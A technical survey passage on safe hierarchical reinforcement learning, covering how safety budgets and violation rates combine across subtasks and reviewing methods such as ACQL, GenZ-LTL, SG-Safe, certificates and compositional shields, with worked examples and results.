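Suppose a task with a safety budget of 10 is split into two subtasks. Giving each subtask 5 keeps the total within 10 but may make the task impossible. If the safe plan that uses the least of the budget needs 7 in the first subtask and 2 in the second, its total of 9 is within the budget, but the first subtask exceeds its share. A split of 7 and 3 would allow the plan. In general, the original constraint still holds if the subtasks' budgets add up to no more than the total, but the designer usually doesn't know how much each subtask needs until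 the agent has learned it.

One way to avoid this problem is to keep a single budget for the whole task instead of dividing it. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that chooses a new waypoint every $k$ steps and has one limit on the total cost across all subtasks. The subtasks then depend on each other, because any cost incurred in one leaves less of the budget for the others.

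Hong and Williams (2022), in *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation*, optimise how the cost budget is divided among subtasks. In their example, a robot has to leave a burning six-room building while keeping the expected damage from the fire within a budget $\Delta$. The fastest way out leads through doors, but each door is locked with probability 0.1, in which case the robot has to take a longer way round. If the robot uses too little of its budget while heading for a door, it takes an unnecessarily slow route. If it uses too much, it has less left for later subtasks, where a little more damage might have saved more time.

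Their program starts with a range of possible budgets for each subtask and repeatedly divides the ranges into smaller ones. For each combination of ranges, it calculates bounds on the best plan, which help it choose where to search next. It can stop at any time with the best plan found so far. This is a planning method, so it needs a model of what each action does before it starts.

Because some subtasks may never happen, Hong and Williams weight the cost of each one by its probability:

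$$\sum_E L(E)\, g(E) \le \Delta$$

Here $L(E)$ is the probability that the robot carries out subtask $E$, and $g(E)$ is the expected cost of doing so. Suppose the cost is damage, and the robot takes 6 units getting to a door, 2 leaving through it, and 20 going the long way round if it's locked. If the door is locked 10% of the time, the expected total is 6 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.8, which is within a limit of 10. But whenever the door is locked, the robot takes 6 + 20 = 26. A limit on expected cost constrains only the average over attempts, so it's the wrong kind of constraint if a single high-damage run would destroy the robot.

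Another approach is to make the remaining budget part of the state, so the agent can take it into account when choosing actions. With a total budget of 10, an agent that spends 7 on the first subtask starts the second with 3 left. If it spends only 4 on the first, it has 6 for the second. Brahmanage and Kumar use this idea in a method that allows an action only if the agent can keep the future cost within the remaining budget. They show that tracking the exact remaining budget works in a deterministic environment but not in one with chance events.

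When the robot reaches the locked door, it has incurred a cost of 6 and has 4 left. The only way out costs 20, so the method allows no action, even though the plan satisfied the original limit on expected cost. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity when the environment involves chance.

### How small violation rates add up

The subtasks also share one budget for the probability of a violation. If each of ten subtasks has a violation rate of 1%, the rate for the whole task can be as high as 10%. This limit holds whether or not the violations are independent.

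To keep the overall rate within 1%, the ten rates must add up to no more than 1%, or 0.1% each if the designer divides the budget equally. An unequal division may be more realistic. For example, nine easy subtasks at 0.05% each use 0.45%, leaving 0.55% for one difficult passage.

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) also starts from the overall requirement. The designer sets a permitted failure probability $\delta$ for the whole task. The method must then find policies for the subtasks, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them, so that the agent reaches the final target with probability at least $1 - \delta$. If every violation counts as a failure, this also limits the violation rate to $\delta$.

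Such low rates take a lot of testing to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that a subtask's violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, all started from states that the previous policies deliver. Ten subtasks need 30,000. Testing the whole chain directly takes much less testing, since about 300 runs without a violation show at the same confidence that its rate is below 1%. However, this gives less information about which subtask to improve and has to be repeated when someone rearranges the subtasks.

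Splitting a task at waypoints can reduce violations. If one policy for the whole task breaks a constraint in 5% of attempts, and ten policies for shorter subtasks each do so in 0.3%, the overall rate falls to at most 3%. Splitting makes the task safer if the average violation rate per subtask is less than the whole-task rate divided by the number of subtasks.

### Constraints that depend on the past

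Suppose a kitchen robot must wash its gripper after touching raw chicken and before touching salad. The first subtask ends when the chicken is in the oven, and the second when the salad is in the bowl. If the state contains only the positions of the gripper and the food, the policy for the second subtask has no information about whether the gripper is clean. Checking the subtasks separately would also miss a violation, because the robot touches only the chicken in the first and only the salad in the second, and the rule is broken only over the whole trajectory.

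The designer can fix this by recording in the state whether the gripper is contaminated. The constraint then becomes "never touch the salad while the gripper is contaminated", which each state either satisfies or violates. Both subtasks can inherit it, and AutoSpec's soundness argument applies again. Splitting the task preserves the original constraint if the state includes everything from the past that the constraint depends on and the hand-off doesn't reset that information.

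DiRL's general definition of an abstract graph allows an edge to have a set of safe trajectories instead of a set of safe states, so a designer could write a rule such as "cross the bridge at most once". But copying that rule to both halves of a split would allow two crossings, one in each half. Here too, the state needs an entry that records whether the agent has already crossed.

Even a simple combination of reaching a target and avoiding a hazard can require memory. Sharpless and colleagues' work on dual objectives describes a robot that must stay out of a fire and should avoid a traffic cone unless crossing it is the only way to the target. Whether the robot should cross depends on whether it has already been to the target, which it can't tell from its current position. They add two numbers to the state, the best value of $r$ so far and the worst value of $q$ so far, and prove that, for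 their tasks, adding more history can't improve the best policy.

More complicated rules may need a longer record. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends value functions to whole histories of states for this reason. But a longer record makes the task larger. Three yes-or-no entries turn the 900 squares of the nine-room building into as many as 7,200 states, which can offset some of the faster learning expected from the waypoints.

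## Methods that enforce safety across subtasks

Even if every subtask has the right constraint, the agent may not obey it. Some methods of enforcing constraints need no advance knowledge of the environment, while others need a partial or complete model of it but can guarantee more.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a separate estimate of safety | Nothing once neural networks are involved | None |
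| Use waypoints to make cautious exploration easier | Nothing | None |
| Build value functions from simpler ones | Correct values, if nothing happens by chance and the simpler values are exact | None |
| Measure each subtask's success rate | A minimum success rate for the whole task, as reliable as the measurements | None, but fixed entry and exit states |
| Prove each subtask's success rate | A proven minimum for the whole task | Complete, including probabilities |
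| Block unsafe actions | No violations, even during training | A map of the possible transitions |

### Penalties and early endings

The simplest ways to discourage violations are to subtract points for them or to end the attempt. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) compared both with its own method, ACQL, on three simulated robots: a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The obstacles were forbidden regions, not solid objects, so only training could keep the robots out.

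LOF trains a separate policy for each goal and penalizes the agent 1,000 points for every step inside an obstacle. CRM-RS ends the attempt when the agent enters one. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the three robots.

| Task | LOF (penalties) | CRM-RS (early endings) | ACQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 96 | 0 | 94 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 90 | 21 | 97 |
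| Reach a goal and always avoid an obstacle | 8 | 3 | 93 |
| Avoid an obstacle until the first goal, then reach a second | 0 | 1 | 82 |
| Keep circling between two goals and always avoid an obstacle | 0 | 0 | 74 |

LOF did well only when the tasks had no obstacles, which is good evidence against relying on penalties. CRM-RS mostly failed even without obstacles, so its results are weaker evidence about whether ending episodes early keeps an agent safe. A low success rate could also mean that the agent stayed safe but never reached its goal, though Manganaris and colleagues conclude that neither method reliably kept the robots out of the obstacles.

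ACQL also had failures. On the fourth task, the moving point succeeded 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 55 percentage points over five training runs, so three runs must have succeeded in every test and two in none.

### A separate estimate of safety

ACQL keeps safety out of the reward. The user writes the task in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until". A program translates this into an automaton, a diagram of the task's stages that resembles an abstract graph. ACQL adds the current stage and its goals to the agent's state and learns two functions. $Q^r(s,a)$ is the usual action value. $Q^c(s,a)$ is the smallest safety margin to expect from then on, and it is negative if the agent is going to break a constraint. The agent picks the best of the safe actions:

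$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\;Q^c(s,a)>0} Q^r(s,a)$$

Suppose going east has a value of 0.9 and a safety margin of −0.2, while going north has a value of 0.6 and a margin of 0.3. The agent goes north. If safety were enforced by a penalty instead, its choice would depend on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

If $c$ is the current margin and $a'$ is the agent's next action, the training target for $Q^c$ is

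$$\gamma_c \min\{c,\; Q^c(s',a')\} + (1-\gamma_c)\,c$$

ACQL gradually raises $\gamma_c$ towards 1, so that the estimate covers events further ahead. Since the state includes the stage of the task, the estimate can also cover events after a hand-off. If a cart is approaching its waypoint too fast to stop before the wall, its margin should therefore be negative before it reaches the waypoint.

When Manganaris and colleagues instead limited the predicted sum of all future violations, which is the more common approach, success on the tasks with obstacles fell from 75% to 5%. They argue that learning whether the agent will ever be unsafe is easier than predicting the sum of its violations. The method also needed hindsight relabelling. Without it, success on the first four tasks fell from 92% to 13%, because the agent rarely received any reward.

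They proved that ACQL converges to the best safe policy when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof doesn't cover the robots in the experiments, which had continuous states and used neural networks. In a further test, a simulated robot arm in all 16 attempts visited three positions in a storage cabinet without a violation. The researchers then ran the same policy on a real arm, in a cabinet with exactly the same dimensions as the simulated one.

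### One policy for many safe subtasks

ACQL has to train again for every new task. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, which trains a single policy that can carry out tasks it was not trained on. During training, the agent receives a random subtask, such as "reach blue and avoid green". It receives another each time it succeeds, and the attempt ends if it breaks the constraint.

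The method measures safety with a function $h(s)$ that is positive in forbidden states. The reachability value

$$V_h(s) = \max_t h(s_t)$$

is the worst violation on the way from state $s$, so a policy is safe if this value is at most zero. From some states, no policy can avoid a violation. There, the training objective ignores the reward and only tries to keep the worst violation small.

Everywhere else, training weighs reward against safety with a multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the policy breaks the constraint. If all states shared one multiplier, caution on open ground could offset violations in a narrow passage. GenZ-LTL therefore learns a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ that depends on the state and the subtask.

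To carry out a new task, a program translates it into an automaton and lists the subtasks that would make progress. The agent chooses the one with the highest value of

$$V_r(s) - \lambda(s)\,V_h(s)$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward. For example, suppose that $\lambda$ is 5 for both of two possible waypoints. The nearer one has an expected reward of 0.8 but a worst violation of 0.2, which gives a score of −0.2. The other has an expected reward of 0.5 and stays safe by a margin of 0.1, which gives a score of 1.0, so the agent heads for that one.

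Guo and colleagues tested the method in a seven-by-seven grid of letters and in a world of coloured zones, where a robot measures distances with lidar. On 16 tasks with a definite end, it succeeded 93–100% of the time and broke a constraint in at most 2% of attempts. They then tested it on endless tasks for ten times the length of a training attempt, or 10,000 steps in the coloured zones. The table shows the percentage of attempts that broke a constraint for this method and two earlier ones.

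| Endless task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green, avoid yellow and magenta | 7 | 39 | 37 |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, avoid magenta | 3 | 38 | 40 |
| Go to yellow and stay there, avoid the other colours | 3 | 13 | 14 |

These are large improvements, but 7% is still a lot for a constraint that the method treats as absolute.

GenZ-LTL's improvement comes partly from simplifying what the robot perceives. Once the subtask is fixed, the robot only needs to know where to go and what to avoid, so GenZ-LTL merges the readings for all forbidden colours into a single reading. In a test with the forbidden zone directly in the way, the safety constraint helped even without this simplification, and the two together worked best.

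A waypoint may also be impossible to reach. GenZ-LTL switches to another subtask if the current one takes somewhat longer than the longest time the agent needed at the end of training. In one test, the robot had to avoid yellow until it reached either an area that was both blue and green or a magenta zone. The blue and green zones were closer but never overlapped. The other methods got stuck there, while GenZ-LTL timed out and switched to the magenta zone. Switching doesn't break the original constraint as long as the agent avoided yellow during the first attempt.

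But switching comes too late if the agent has already followed the first waypoint into a room with no exit. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one subtask at a time can miss a solution that exists. The policy also receives only the current subtask, so it can't slow down for a stricter constraint in the next one.

### Waypoints that make cautious exploration easier

Safety constraints make long tasks harder to learn, because a cautious agent explores less. It may never get far enough from the start to find a route to a distant goal. Waypoints can help the agent reach the goal safely.

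Gorbov and Panov use waypoints this way in SG-Safe, which trains two policies together. The waypoint policy proposes intermediate goals, and the safe policy uses them to explore towards the final goal under a limit on the attempt's total cost. In designs of this kind, the waypoint policy learns from the safe policy's experience, so its proposals can reflect what a cautious agent can reach.

On Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, SG-Safe succeeded 87% of the time and collided 3% of the time. The best safe method without waypoints succeeded 40% of the time and collided 5% of the time. SG-Safe therefore had one collision for every 29 successes, while the other method had one for every eight. Most of this difference comes from SG-Safe's higher success rate, since the collision rates are close.

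In a driving simulation, SG-Safe succeeded in 90% of attempts and again collided in 3%, while no safe method with a single policy succeeded in more than 36%. A conventional planner with full information about the environment succeeded in 34% and collided in 51%. It also needed 10 to 30 seconds of planning per attempt, whereas SG-Safe needed none.

A limit on total cost doesn't rule out individual collisions, and the waypoint itself may be in a dangerous place. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov address the second problem in ITES, the method with a single cost limit for all subtasks. They give it a learned model of the environment and train it to propose safe waypoints and reach them safely. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation Guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* also plans with safe waypoints, using a graph of visited states. It learns to estimate distance and danger, then removes the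 unsafe parts of the graph so that planned routes avoid them.

### Combining value functions

A method can also check whether a waypoint leaves the agent able to finish the task. Sharpless and colleagues did this for targets where the agent must stay safe after arriving, and they derived a similar rule for visiting two targets in either order. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be positive inside the first and second target, and let $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ be positive if the agent can reach the respective target from $s$. The whole task then has the same value as reaching a single target defined by

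$$\tilde r(s) = \max\bigl\{\min\{r_1(s), V_2(s)\},\; \min\{r_2(s), V_1(s)\}\bigr\}$$

This is positive where the agent is in one target and can still reach the other. Suppose the agent in the nine-room building has to visit both the dead-end room and the north-east room. In the dead-end room, $r_1$ is positive but $V_2$ is negative, so going there first doesn't count. In the north-east room, $r_2$ and $V_1$ are both positive, because the agent can walk back to the centre room and through the one-way door. The formula therefore gives the right order without anyone specifying it.

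The training method, DOHJ-PPO, uses separate networks for the simpler values and trains them alongside the main policy. If the network for avoiding hazards trained alone, it might learn to stay safe in a corner far from any target. Its training therefore starts from states that the main policy visits, much as DiRL trains each policy from the states that the previous policies reach.

Sharpless and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods on simulated tasks that included a hopping robot and an F-16 fighter jet. DOHJ-PPO came first or second on every task. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives, such as reaching the target or avoiding the hazard, but few achieved both on the harder tasks.

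The proofs assume that actions have fixed effects, so the researchers also added random disturbances to a simulated running robot. With moderate disturbances, DOHJ-PPO still did better than the three strongest alternatives. With strong ones, all the methods did equally badly at reaching a target and staying safe, but DOHJ-PPO was still clearly better at visiting two targets. These comparisons use each method's best results from three training runs, so typical results may be worse.

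### Measured success rates and a minimum for the whole task

None of these methods tells the designer how often the finished agent will fail. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* starts from a required success rate, counting contact with a hazard as failure, and works out what each subtask must achieve. The method works as follows:

1. The designer specifies the entry states, exit states and time limit of each subtask.
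2. A program looks for the lowest required success rates that would let some sequence of subtasks meet the overall requirement.
3. The method trains the subtask that is furthest below its required rate, then runs the policy 300 times to estimate its success rate.
4. If a subtask uses up its training budget, the program treats the rate it has reached as its limit and recalculates the others.
5. Training ends when the estimated rates satisfy the overall requirement or when no plan can.

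Here, every exit state of one subtask is also an entry state of the next. So if the policy for each subtask $i$ succeeds with probability at least $p_i$ from every one of its entry states, a sequence of $k$ subtasks succeeds with probability at least $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$, as in DiRL's guarantee. DiRL measures its success rates only from the states where the previous subtask ends in one particular sequence, whereas the rates here hold from every entry state, so the designer can rearrange the subtasks and reuse the rates.

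The researchers tested this in a labyrinth with 1,600 states and 12 possible subtasks, where one action in ten went wrong and some rooms contained lava. The agent had to reach the goal at least 95% of the time. The method first trained policies for the four subtasks on the shortest route, which ran past the lava. After 500,000 training steps, the policy for one lava room still succeeded only 88% of the time. The method then switched to a longer route without lava and required a 99% success rate on each of that route's five subtasks, since $0.99^5$ is just over 0.95.

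Training took fewer than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy. In a version with a rolling ball and continuous positions, the method needed 450,000 steps, while a single policy still failed after 13 million. The single policies had no information about entry and exit states, so part of the advantage comes from the designer's knowledge. In a later test with four labyrinths made from the same six rooms, the method solved the last one without further training because it already had suitable policies and estimates of their success rates.

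The guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. If a policy succeeds in 297 of 300 test runs, its true success rate could be as low as 97.4% (at 95% confidence). With five subtasks at that rate, the guaranteed overall success rate would be only 88%. The runs also start from randomly chosen entry states, so the average can be high even if the policy does poorly from a few of them.

### Proving the success rates

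With a complete model of the environment, a program can prove a minimum success rate instead of estimating it. CLAPS, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) describe in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, does this for each edge of an abstract graph. Besides the policy, it trains a second network as a certificate. This is a function $C(s)$ that is never negative and meets three conditions for a required success rate $p$:

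- $C(s)$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $C(s)$ is at least $1/(1-p)$ in every forbidden state.
- Until the agent reaches the target, each step lowers $C$ on average by at least some fixed amount.

For a success rate of 99%, $C$ starts at 1 or less and would have to rise to 100 before the agent could enter a forbidden state. A quantity that is never negative and falls on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of climbing from 1 to 100. $C$ also can't keep falling forever, so if the agent stays safe, it must eventually reach the target.

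Certificates for five edges at 99% give a minimum of 95% for the whole task, as in the labyrinth, but without sampling error. A program has to check the third condition throughout the state space, which requires knowing each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. With continuous states, it checks a fine grid of points and allows for how much $C$ can change between them. The number of grid points grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and the CLAPS experiments used only a nine-room building with random disturbances.

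### Shields built from parts

An agent trained by any of these methods may still break constraints many times while learning. A shield prevents this by blocking every action that could lead to a forbidden state or to one that makes a violation unavoidable. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build shields for agents that can't tell exactly where they are.

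In their example, the agent moves around a grid with dead zones that it can't leave. It perceives only whether its square is ordinary, a dead zone or the target, and each move takes it one or two squares. Suppose it starts three squares west of a dead zone and moves east. It is now one or two squares away and can't tell which. From either square, another move east could end in the dead zone, so the shield blocks it.

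The shield therefore has to account for every set of squares where the agent might be. A grid of 64 squares has $2^{64} - 1$ such sets, or about 18 billion billion. If the designer divides the grid into quarters of 16 squares, each quarter has only 65,535 sets, and Carr and colleagues can compute the four shields in parallel.

Each quarter's model also includes the squares just outside the quarter that the agent could reach in one move, so that the shields fit together at the borders. These extra squares increase the number of sets, but the total stays far below that for the whole grid. In each model, an agent that reaches one of these squares stays there, because the neighbouring quarter's shield covers what happens next. The hand-off is safe only if that shield has a safe action for every set of squares where the agent might then be.

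Carr and colleagues report that this lets them protect agents in environments about 100 times as large as earlier model-based methods could handle. The shielded agents also learned better policies than unshielded ones and needed fewer attempts, especially with sparse rewards. A likely reason is that they wasted no attempts in dead zones.

A shield requires less knowledge than a certificate because it needs only a map of the possible transitions, not their probabilities. Extra transitions on the map only make the agent more cautious than necessary, but a missing one can make the shield useless. If the map of the nine-room building shows a solid wall in place of the one-way door, the shield will let the agent walk east out of the centre room and into the dead end.
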